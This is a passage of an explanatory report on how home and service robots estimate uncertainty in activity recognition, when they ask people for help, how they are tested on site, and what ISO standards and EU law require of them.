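- Reconstruction error: an autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of a signal, tries to complete the new recording. If it does badly, the movement is probably unlike anything in its training data.
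- Distance in feature space: the network turns each recording into a point, and similar recordings lie close together. The method groups the training points into clusters and measures how far the new point is from the nearest cluster's centre.
- Monte Carlo dropout: the classifier labels the same recording 100 times, with a different random part of the network switched off each time. If its outputs vary a lot, the prediction is uncertain.

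For each method, the researchers set a threshold that only 1% of familiar recordings would exceed. They flagged recordings above it red and the rest green. They then measured how often the flag was appropriate, meaning green for a correct label or red for a wrong one. The new activity was running, which they had left out of training along with one of the 15 people. The new dataset came from other people, devices and sensor positions.

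| Method | New activity | New person | New dataset | Familiar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 77.0% | 71.2% | 54.7% | 79.6% |
| Distance | 70.2% | 73.0% | 70.3% | 80.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 20.9% | 73.9% | 39.9% | 80.6% |
| All three in sequence | 78.5% | 71.4% | 80.3% | 78.7% |

Each of the three methods came first for a different shift. The lead for the new person is too small to mean much, since only one person was left out, but the other differences are large. A classifier with no label for running always mislabels it, so the scores for the new activity are the share of running that got a red flag. Monte Carlo dropout gave 79% of it a green flag. This method detects disagreement between versions of one network, and all the versions had learned the same fixed list of activities, so they could easily agree on the same wrong label.

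A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen can't choose the right method because it isn't told which shift it faces. It may well face all of them at once, for example when an unfamiliar visitor sits down on the floor. Balditsyn and colleagues therefore ran the checks in sequence and flagged a recording if any check exceeded its threshold. This combination did best for the new activity and the new dataset. For the new person, it scored about two points below the best method. It took about 0.06 seconds per recording on a data-centre graphics processor, which is fast enough for a robot that produces one label per second.

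Three checks also produce more false flags than one. If each wrongly flags 1% of familiar recordings, together they could flag up to 3%, or about 1,700 of the 57,600 labels in a sixteen-hour day. A flag should therefore make the robot look again before it interrupts anyone.

There are two reasons for caution about these results. Balditsyn and colleagues chose running as the new activity because it was clearly separate from the others, so a subtler one would probably be harder to detect. The scores on familiar data are also hard to explain. They report that the classifier was over 95% accurate on that data, and each threshold should flag only 1% of recordings. At least 94% of the decisions to flag or not flag a recording should therefore have been appropriate, but the figure in the table is about 80%.

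### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction replaces the single best label with a set of labels, and makes the set large enough to include the right label in a chosen share of cases. It works with any model that outputs confidence scores, even badly calibrated ones. The "split" version sets some labelled clips aside for calibration. With 99 such clips and a target of at most 10% errors, the procedure is:

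1. Run the model on the 99 clips, none of which it saw in training.
2. Give each clip a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right label. A high score means that the model gave the right label little support.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, with n clips and an error target of ε, this is number (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. Here it is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
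4. For each new clip, keep every label whose own score, 1 minus its confidence, is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.80, so the robot keeps every label with at least 20% confidence. It finds a man on the bedroom floor, and the model outputs "lying" with 55% confidence, "fallen" with 30%, "sitting" with 10% and "other" with 5%. The robot's set of labels is therefore "lying" and "fallen".

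The guarantee holds because, if the new clip comes from the same source as the 99 calibration clips, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the set includes the right label. With 99 calibration clips, the strictest possible error target is 1%, which uses the highest calibration score as the threshold. For a stricter target, the robot would need more clips or would have to keep every label.

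The 90% is an average over many possible calibration sets, but a robot usually has only one. With 99 clips, its true rate will usually be between about 84% and 95%. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used 400 calibration examples and a slightly stricter threshold to give a 99% chance of meeting the target.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to each activity separately (Bary, Fuchs and Macq, 2025, *Conformal Predictions for Human Action Recognition with Vision-Language Models*). If 1% of clips show a fallen person, the robot could leave "fallen" out of the prediction set for every one of those clips and still meet a 90% target. A developer can avoid this by calculating a separate threshold for "fallen" from clips of fallen people. This takes at least nine clips for a 90% target and 99 for a 99% target, and the clips should show real accidents, which are scarce.

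A set can also be too large to be useful. Bary and colleagues applied conformal prediction to K400 using CLIP, which labelled only 54% of the clips correctly. Most sets contained far fewer than the 400 possible labels, but some were very large. By adjusting how sharply CLIP's confidence was concentrated on a few labels, they shrank the largest sets by up to 77 labels, but the average set grew. A person watching a monitor might cope with a list of five labels, but a robot can't read out dozens of possible activities to somebody in the kitchen. A more accurate model still helps here because it can meet the same target with smaller sets.

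### What to do with "lying, fallen"

The number of labels in the prediction set matters less than whether they require different actions. If the set contains "eating" and "drinking", the robot can carry on, because it would keep out of the way in both cases. "Lying" and "fallen" require opposite responses, so choosing "lying" because it has the higher score would ignore the uncertainty the set is meant to show.

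The robot should first collect more evidence by driving to where it can see the man's face and checking its recent video for how he got there. If both labels remain, it should ask him whether he needs help. A clear answer could settle the matter. If he doesn't answer within a set time, the robot needs a rule for what to do next, which conformal prediction doesn't provide. The prediction set also doesn't give the probability that he has fallen, so the cost formula still needs a calibrated estimate.

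### How a new home breaks the guarantee

The argument about ranks requires the calibration clips and the new clip to be exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference. Clips drawn at random from one large collection are exchangeable, but a clip from a new home generally isn't exchangeable with the calibration clips, because the room, the person and the robot's viewpoint have all changed.

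Suppose the developer calibrated the robot in a bright test flat, and it now works in a dim kitchen where the worktop often hides people's hands. If the right label falls below the 20% confidence cutoff in 30% of the new clips, the prediction sets will include it only 70% of the time instead of 90%. The robot would get no warning, and its sets might even be small, because an overconfident model can give one wrong label nearly all its confidence.

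Calibrating in the new home would help, but the clips need to come from different days and activities, because 99 consecutive windows from one breakfast amount to little more than one example. Even then, the robot's own actions affect what it sees next, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that exchangeability is less plausible when decisions follow one another. Ren and colleagues solve part of this problem by calibrating on whole tasks. They give each task the confidence of its least confident correct step, so the guarantee covers the complete plan. They imagine a robot collecting its calibration examples from its user at home. That is a lot to ask of a new owner, since labelling 400 examples took the researchers about 1.5 hours for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps.

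### Robots that ask people

KnowNo, a system by Ren and colleagues, is an early example of using conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed. Conformal prediction then removes the options with too little support. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose. For example, if someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, the robot should ask which one they mean.

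A newer system, R2-VLA, makes the same choice for individual movements. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a network to predict how far the robot's next movement will be from an expert's. If the predicted difference is above a threshold, the robot asks for help. To set the threshold, they ran whole tasks and counted failures. For example, ten or fewer failures in 100 runs would be good evidence that the true failure rate is below 20%, because a 20% rate would produce so few failures only about 0.6% of the time. They made this test stricter when they tried many thresholds, because one could pass by luck.

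| System and test | Success without help | Success with help | How often it got help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, sorting toy food with a real arm | 38% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| KnowNo, real robot in an office kitchen | 51% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| R2-VLA with the π0-FAST model, simulated LIBERO tasks | 62.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% of decisions |
| R2-VLA with the smaller MiniVLA model, same tasks | 51.8% | 62.8% | 20.8% of decisions |

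KnowNo's guarantee covers only the plan. In the office kitchen, with a target of 85%, it chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because the robot sometimes failed to carry out the plan. The guarantee also assumes that the robot has identified the objects correctly. If its perception model misclassified a fallen man as resting, the planner could assign high confidence to the wrong action.

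A robot that asks for help can have a high success rate even if its model is weak. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, plans were still right 87% of the time, but the system needed help in 86% of tasks instead of 67%. A developer comparing robots therefore needs both success and help rates, preferably at several thresholds. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (Yin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that summarises success across different rates of help. The paper also distinguishes unclear instructions from unfamiliar tasks, which matters because repeating a request doesn't help a robot that doesn't know how to fulfil it.

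With R2-VLA, the π0-FAST robot succeeded in 72.0% of tasks when it chose when to ask for help, against 65.5% when it got help equally often but at random moments. On LIBERO's longest tasks, however, it got help with two thirds of its decisions and still failed more than half the time. It met its target there because Liu and colleagues had set the target success rate at only 40%, so a valid statistical guarantee can hold for a robot too unreliable for any household to accept.

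Some systems ask for much less help. In a task with a cup, the method in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) needed a person to take over the controls for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in. The method keeps this figure low by asking short questions first and requesting control only when none of its possible movements would work. This rate can't be compared directly with the 49% in the table. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that such rates depend heavily on calibration and the choice of threshold, and recommends publishing details of the calibration data alongside them.

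With *CLEVER* (Lee, Birr and colleagues, 2025), a robot can also learn from the person's answer. The researchers invited 13 people to bring any object they liked, including transparent and soft ones. When the system was unsure what an object was, it asked, and the person named the object and showed it from several sides. On average, the system needed two such lessons per object to reach 85% confidence, with about 18 seconds of training each time. It decided correctly whether to ask 91.2% of the time, and its calibration error was 5.4 points. The researchers also tried the system on a humanoid robot with an apple, a banana and a T-shirt.

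The system had more difficulty giving well-calibrated confidence when differences were small, as with a red pear after it had learned about apples. The same weakness in activity recognition would affect the most important cases, because a fallen person can look very much like a resting one. An owner also can't teach a robot about falls as easily as about a new mug, since any fall they demonstrate will be staged.

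### When the only person present has fallen

All these systems rely on getting an answer when they ask for help. Ren and colleagues assume that the person gives help faithfully whenever the robot needs it, and R2-VLA's "expert" is another trained model that always responds. In a home, the only person the robot can ask may have fallen and be unable to answer.

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, do allow for missing answers. They trained an exploration robot to decide when to alert a remote operator, who might be busy, inexperienced or tired of alerts. The training rewards an alert as justified if nobody responds and the robot stays stuck, and penalises it as unnecessary if the robot frees itself. But the robot has no other source of help when an alert goes unanswered, which might be acceptable if it is stuck in a tunnel but not if a person is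 lying on the floor.

Silence is also evidence about the person. Return to the man in the bedroom, and suppose that the true probability that he has fallen is 30%. If a resting person answers 80% of the time and a fallen person 40% of the time, silence raises the probability to 56%:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 56%

At night, a resting person is probably asleep. If only 10% of resting people answer, the same calculation gives a 22% probability of a fall, so silence makes a fall slightly less likely than before. Both results are far above the 2% threshold for calling in the earlier example, so under that example's assumptions the robot should call in either case. It should call soon, because the simple formula leaves out the harm caused by delay.

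A spoken answer isn't always reliable either. Someone who is confused or embarrassed may say they are fine and then fail to get up. The robot could ask them to sit up or move an arm, then check again a minute later. The final step can't depend on the person's cooperation, so the robot needs a time limit and a relative or alarm centre to contact. Developers should test this with people who give no answer, a wrong answer or an unclear one.

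### Estimating accuracy after installation

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates a model's accuracy in a new home without labelled clips from that home. This is useful because few owners would label hundreds of clips, and asking them about individual cases doesn't measure overall accuracy. If the model is 90% accurate on labelled test data, the developer finds the confidence level that 90% of those test clips exceed. If only 62% of the clips from the new home exceed that level, the estimated accuracy there is 62%.

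The weakness is that a model can be confidently wrong in the new home. *REFIT* (Tang, 2026) shows how much this matters when people wear a motion sensor on the other wrist or strap it on the wrong way round, so that the model receives familiar movements on the wrong axes. REFIT compares simple statistics of the new signals, such as the average direction of gravity, with those of the training data. It then turns or mirrors the axes to make the statistics match before applying ATC.

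Tang tested this on 2,202 real changes of sensor position among 65 people whose data had not been used to train the models. He counted a correction as successful if it brought accuracy to within 10 points of the level with the sensor in its usual place. ATC was much better at separating successful corrections from failed ones when REFIT applied it after the correction rather than before. Given one of each, it would rate the successful one higher 92.5% of the time after the correction and 68.6% of the time before it, compared with 50% for guessing.

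If the estimate is too low, REFIT can ask the user to put the sensor back properly. With one simple rule, it kept 85.2% of the successful corrections and rejected 95.2% of the failed ones. The model's average accuracy was 83.1% in the cases it kept and 27.5% in those it rejected. Most of the failures came from sensors on an entirely different part of the body, which rotating the axes cannot correct, but the estimate also worked well among sensors that had only moved to the other side of the body.

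A robot with a camera has no equally simple correction for a new kitchen. Software could adjust for a tilted camera or poor exposure, but not for a worktop that hides the person or a resident who moves in an unfamiliar way. Until someone tests ATC on such changes, REFIT's weaker result before correction is probably the safer guide to how well ATC would work.

The correction also depends on how the robot collects its unlabelled data. On one dataset, REFIT's correction gave 85.1% accuracy when it used 256 short recordings taken at random from different activities, but only 50.1% when it used 256 consecutive ones, about 21 minutes of data. A newly installed robot should therefore sample whole days before it estimates its accuracy, and avoid risky actions until then. Even then, the estimate won't show whether the robot detects falls, which are too rare to affect overall accuracy.

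## Testing robots on site before release: a three-year trial of service robots

A robot that can ask for help when it is unsure may still be unfit to leave alone with somebody. Its sellers and buyers first need evidence from tests in the kind of place where it will work. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on three robots between 2023 and 2025. One robot picks up litter in parks, one sweeps a pedestrian underpass and one recommends books in a public library. None of the results comes from a home, but safety experts in the trial checked whether robots detect people in their way, which activity recognition leaderboards don't measure.

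### How the panel chose what to measure

The three robots did such different jobs that they could not all be given the same tasks under the same rules, as teams are in competitions such as RoboCup@Home. Each robot's team therefore proposed its own measures in four categories: the task, interaction with people, safety and economic viability. A panel of roboticists, psychologists, safety experts and economists revised the proposals at a workshop in Bonn in December 2023. Each robot then had a one-day test under controlled conditions and another in a public place.

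For the park robot, the panel agreed to scatter a known number of cigarette butts and bottle caps, count hits, misses and false alarms, and time the cleaning. For the library robot, it drew up a checklist with each item scored from 0 to 5. Recommending books made up 60% of the total, the robot's technical functions 20%, and the greeting and farewell 10% each. Panel members rated the quality of interaction themselves, and no passers-by filled in a questionnaire. The teams assessed economic viability by working through business-planning methods and writing a business plan, which produced no figures to compare.

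Fifteen people served on the panel over the three years, with four to seven at each event. The projects that ran the robots also had members on it, so it was not fully independent.

### From a synthetic lawn to a real park

| Robot | Controlled test | Public test |
|---|---|---|
| Angsa, picking up litter | 24 of 31 and 18 of 25 pieces, on a synthetic lawn | 16 of 23 pieces on grass, 15 of 15 on gravel |
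| Adlatus, sweeping | 10 of 10 coffee spills and 9 of 10 pieces of paper | Removed paper and broken glass, but spread the coffee around |
| Pepper, recommending books | 35.7% on the checklist | 43.2% on the checklist |

The park robot collected a similar share of the litter on the synthetic lawn (77% and 72%) and on real grass (70%), but it missed pieces for different reasons. In the controlled test it mostly missed items such as rubber bands and cable ties, which it wasn't designed to find. (The totals of 31 and 25 assume that the published counts of butts and caps exclude these items.) In the park, some bottle caps were stuck in the grass, and most of the other missed pieces lay where the robot had steered around people. A developer who ranked robots by litter collected would therefore have penalised this one for keeping its distance from people.

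The robot's own count was much less reliable than the panel's. During the 41-minute run on grass, the panel had 23 pieces of its own to check, while the project's internal report listed 219 collected items. Most of these were cigarette butts already in the park, but the software had also counted similar-looking objects, such as rotten leaves, as butts. The panel had planned to measure false alarms, but the published results contain only hits and misses. A home robot that recorded the meals or pills it saw would need the same kind of outside check.

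The sweeping robot cleaned slightly faster in public, at about 14.4 square metres a minute instead of 13.5, so a ranking by speed would have shown an improvement even though the robot no longer removed coffee. The library robot's gain of 7.5 points is meaningless because Memmesheimer and colleagues scored only one conversation in each setting. In the public conversation, the robot repeatedly misunderstood the visitor and failed to give the book's location.

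### Cylinders that stand in for people

Engineers can't drive a machine at a child to see whether it stops, so they use test pieces, which are simple objects that represent a person or part of one. IEC 61496-3, a standard for optical safety sensors, specifies cylinders and cones that represent bodies, legs and other body parts. Some are covered in a black material that reflects 1.8% of the light, like black corduroy trousers, some in a white material that reflects 80% to 90%, and some in a retroreflective material that sends light straight back to the sensor. ISO 3691-4, a standard for driverless industrial trucks, specifies two dark cylinders, one for a standing person and one for a person lying down.

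These standards apply mostly to industrial sites. Memmesheimer and colleagues point out that they assume healthy adults of working age who have learned about the dangers of their workplace, and consider harm to only one person at a time. A small child in a park doesn't know what the robot might do and may be unable to get out of its way. The same is true in many homes, where a resident with dementia may not remember that there is a robot.

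The panel therefore agreed on new test pieces for the park robot. They had to represent what the robot would meet there, give repeatable results and be quick to set up:

| Stands for | Shape | Surface |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, standing | 1 m tall and 12 cm wide, tapering to 4.5 cm at the ground | Dark cloth or denim |
| Five-year-old, squatting | Cylinder, 50 cm tall and 30 cm wide | Dark cloth or denim |
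| Hiking pole | Pipe, 125 cm long and 2 cm wide | Dark cloth or denim |
| Leg of a charcoal grill | Pipe, 55 cm long and 1.1 cm wide | Chrome |

The hiking pole is on the list because a robot that drives into one can make the person using it fall. The grill leg is so thin and shiny that even safety laser scanners have trouble detecting it, and a robot that knocks over a grill could scatter hot embers. Homes have similar hazards, such as walking sticks and the metal legs of walking frames.

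The robot's camera detected the objects in most cases but missed the grill leg. Memmesheimer and colleagues don't report how many attempts they made with each object, so we can't calculate detection rates. Only the bumper belonged to a safety function, which is safety engineers' term for a part of the control system that protects people from a hazard. Because the camera had no such role, the park robot's protection was guaranteed only once it touched somebody.

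For this reason, the experts also measured how hard the robot hits. They drove it at 0.3 metres per second into devices that imitate the softness of the human body, a method also used to test industrial robots and automatic doors. Under remote control, the robot drove faster and exceeded the acceptable force. The sweeping robot, which had a certified laser scanner, stopped in time for a black cylinder and at the edge of a staircase. The experts could test little on the library robot because it never left its charger.

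A test with a cylinder can show whether a robot detects something in its way, but not whether it can recognize what a person is doing. A truck passes the test with the lying cylinder if it stops. A home robot that passed the same test would stop in front of a man on his kitchen floor, but stopping would not help it determine whether he had fallen. Detection still has to come first, because a robot can't label what a person is doing if it hasn't detected him. A high score on K400 is no evidence that a robot can detect people, because the benchmark's clips usually show the action already in view.

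The panel did no safety tests in the public places. Memmesheimer and colleagues say this was because the robots had not changed since the controlled tests and because such tests were beyond the trial's scope. The first reason is hard to check, because the researchers describe the robots as continuously developed and did not systematically record software versions. Even an unchanged robot can perform differently in a new place. For example, a camera that detects a denim cylinder on a synthetic lawn might miss it in low sun or tall grass.

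### A shared procedure instead of shared measures

Memmesheimer and colleagues conclude that the procedure carries over from one robot to another, but the measures themselves do not. They propose that a team describe where and how its robot will be used, choose measures in the four categories, justify each choice and document what it left out. Safety is compulsory, and good results elsewhere cannot make up for a safety failure. This is an advantage over a single score. On the library checklist, a robot could score zero for its technical functions and still reach 80%. If a home robot were scored this way, good cooking could earn it a high total even if it failed to stop for a child.

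Buyers and developers could no longer compare robots if one company measured litter per hour and another measured complaints per week. Companies would also be tempted to propose measures that suit their products, and a panel that includes the robot's own team might not reject them. Leaderboards have faults, but they avoid this problem because companies can't choose their own test.

Memmesheimer and colleagues accept part of this objection and would allow direct comparisons between sufficiently similar uses. Many home robots will do similar jobs in similar rooms, so the argument against common measures is weaker for them than for a park robot and a library robot. Even very different robots can share some tests. For example, any robot that drives around small children could be tested with the same child-sized cylinders. Whether the procedure generalises beyond these three robots is also untested,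 and Memmesheimer and colleagues say that it needs validation in further deployments.

### How many trials a reliability claim needs

No test in the trial was large enough to show that a robot is reliable. The park robot collected all 15 pieces of litter on gravel, but a robot that misses 18% of litter would also collect all 15 about one time in 20.

The general calculation is short. If a robot fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the p for which this chance is 5%:

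(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100 therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. If one trial fails, showing the lower rate takes about 4,700 trials in total.

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is not especially strict, since a robot that passes close to somebody 20 times a day would fail about once every 50 days. The test also doesn't reliably pass good robots. A robot with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, would have a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials.

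Running 3,000 obstacle-detection trials is feasible, since at two minutes per approach they would take 100 hours. Testing on rare events such as falls takes much longer. To show that a detector misses fewer than one real fall in 10, a developer needs about 29 real falls without a miss. At one fall per 1,000 days, the rate behind Bagalà and colleagues' estimate, that means monitoring about 80 people for a year. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 would mean monitoring more than 8,000 people for a year. No company will do this before release, so claims of near-perfect fall detection have to rest on staged falls, which have the problems that OmniFall exposed.

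Testing alone can't support the strictest safety claims either. To show that a stopping system fails dangerously at most once in a million hours, testers would have to run it for about three million hours, or 340 years, without a failure. Safety assessors therefore also review the design documents or source code. This works for a bumper and a relay but much less well for a neural network, because reading the network's code shows very little about how it will respond to an unfamiliar kitchen.

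The count also applies only to the version the developer tested. An update to the perception model could introduce new failures that the old trials would not rule out.

### Why 3,000 trials in one home are not enough

The calculation assumes that trials are independent, but trials in the same home are not. Suppose the robot's camera can't detect chrome, like the one that missed the grill leg, and one home in ten has chrome-legged chairs. The robot could pass 3,000 trials in a row in a home without these chairs, then hit one on its first day in a home that has them. To have a 95% chance of finding this problem, the developer has to test in about 29 homes, and testing for a few days in each would reveal more than testing for a year in one.

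Statisticians describe this loss of information with a correction for clustered data:

effective trials = all trials / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of trials in each home, and ρ measures how similar the results within a home are. At ρ = 0, every trial counts in full. At ρ = 1, each home counts as a single trial, however long the robot stays there. OrganicHAR, the kitchen system whose accuracy ranged from 60% to 95% across five homes, gives a rough idea of a realistic value. The spread between its homes implies a ρ of about 0.11. With ρ = 0.1, 3,000 trials without a failure would support these claims:

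| Homes | Trials in each | Effective trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 100 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 300 | 10 | 1,579 | 0.19% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

The exact figures depend on ρ, which a developer can't estimate from a trial without failures. Its value may also differ between rare accidents and OrganicHAR's everyday errors. The homes also have to resemble those of future customers. If only people with tidy, spacious flats volunteer, recruiting more of them won't show what happens in a cramped flat.

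Long testing in a single home is still useful to the person who lives there. A thousand trials without a failure in her kitchen are good evidence of how the robot will perform there, at least until something in the kitchen changes, such as the chairs.

### What standards require

The main safety standard for home robots is ISO 13482, published in 2014 for "personal care robots". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has been revising it, and the new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. It may have been published since, because Intertek, a testing company, refers to an "updated EN ISO 13482:2026" on the page for its webinar *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. The new edition will cover service robots in personal and commercial use, but not medical applications, so a robot sold as a medical fall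 detector would need to meet other rules.

ISO's draft for comment (2024), an earlier version of the revision, indicates what the standard requires of perception. It has clauses on sensing objects and the driving surface, on collisions, and on autonomous decisions and actions, the last of which includes a part on verification. The severity of a possible injury, the likelihood of the hazardous event and the person's ability to avoid it determine how dependable a safety function must be. The requirement could therefore be stricter when a person has limited ability to step aside. None of the headings concerns recognising what somebody is doing, although a wrong label that leads to a dangerous movement might fall under autonomous decisions.

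ISO is also drafting rules common to industrial and service robots. According to the scope of this early draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2026), people of "any age or ability" may use service robots, whereas industrial robots work where public access is barred or restricted. This would remove the assumption that users are healthy, instructed adults, but test pieces for children and older people would still be needed.

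### What EU law requires in late 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the 2006 machinery directive on 20 January 2027. According to *The new European Machinery Regulation* from BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, the regulation adds requirements for AI-driven and autonomous machines, and harmonised standards will spell them out.

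Manufacturers will no longer be able to certify the safety of some products alone. A European Parliament summary lists six categories that need third-party assessment, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. A neural network that stops a robot from hitting people could fall under these rules, though it is debatable whether a network that stops learning once it leaves the factory is "self-evolving". A network that only decides when to offer tea has no safety function, so it would not be covered.

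This gives manufacturers a reason to build home robots like the park robot, with a simple bumper for safety and a camera for everything else. Such a robot is easier to certify, but its certificate would depend on the bumper and be little evidence of whether the robot can use its camera to distinguish resting from falling.

Some home robots may not fall under the regulation. CECheck's compliance guide, *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, lists an exclusion for household appliances for domestic use. That description fits a robot vacuum cleaner better than a machine with arms that helps people get dressed.

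The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would also have imposed its own high-risk requirements on machinery. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the law so that most of these requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. If a home robot contains high-risk AI and falls under a product law that the change did not affect, the AI Act's own rules will apply to it directly from the same date.

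The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether an AI system counts as high-risk. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems meant solely for user assistance or convenience don't perform a safety function. The same activity recognition model could therefore be treated differently in two robots, depending on whether the manufacturer intends it to prevent accidents or to choose when to serve lunch. The lunch robot's model could still qualify under the second criterion if a wrong label might make the robot hit someone with its arm.

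None of these EU laws sets a minimum accuracy for activity recognition or refers to a leaderboard. The requirements due by 2028 must reflect the AI Act's provisions on monitoring products after sale. Such monitoring could eventually provide better evidence than any trial before release, provided that somebody checks what the robots record, because a thousand robots in a thousand homes would produce more varied data in a week than a developer could collect in years.
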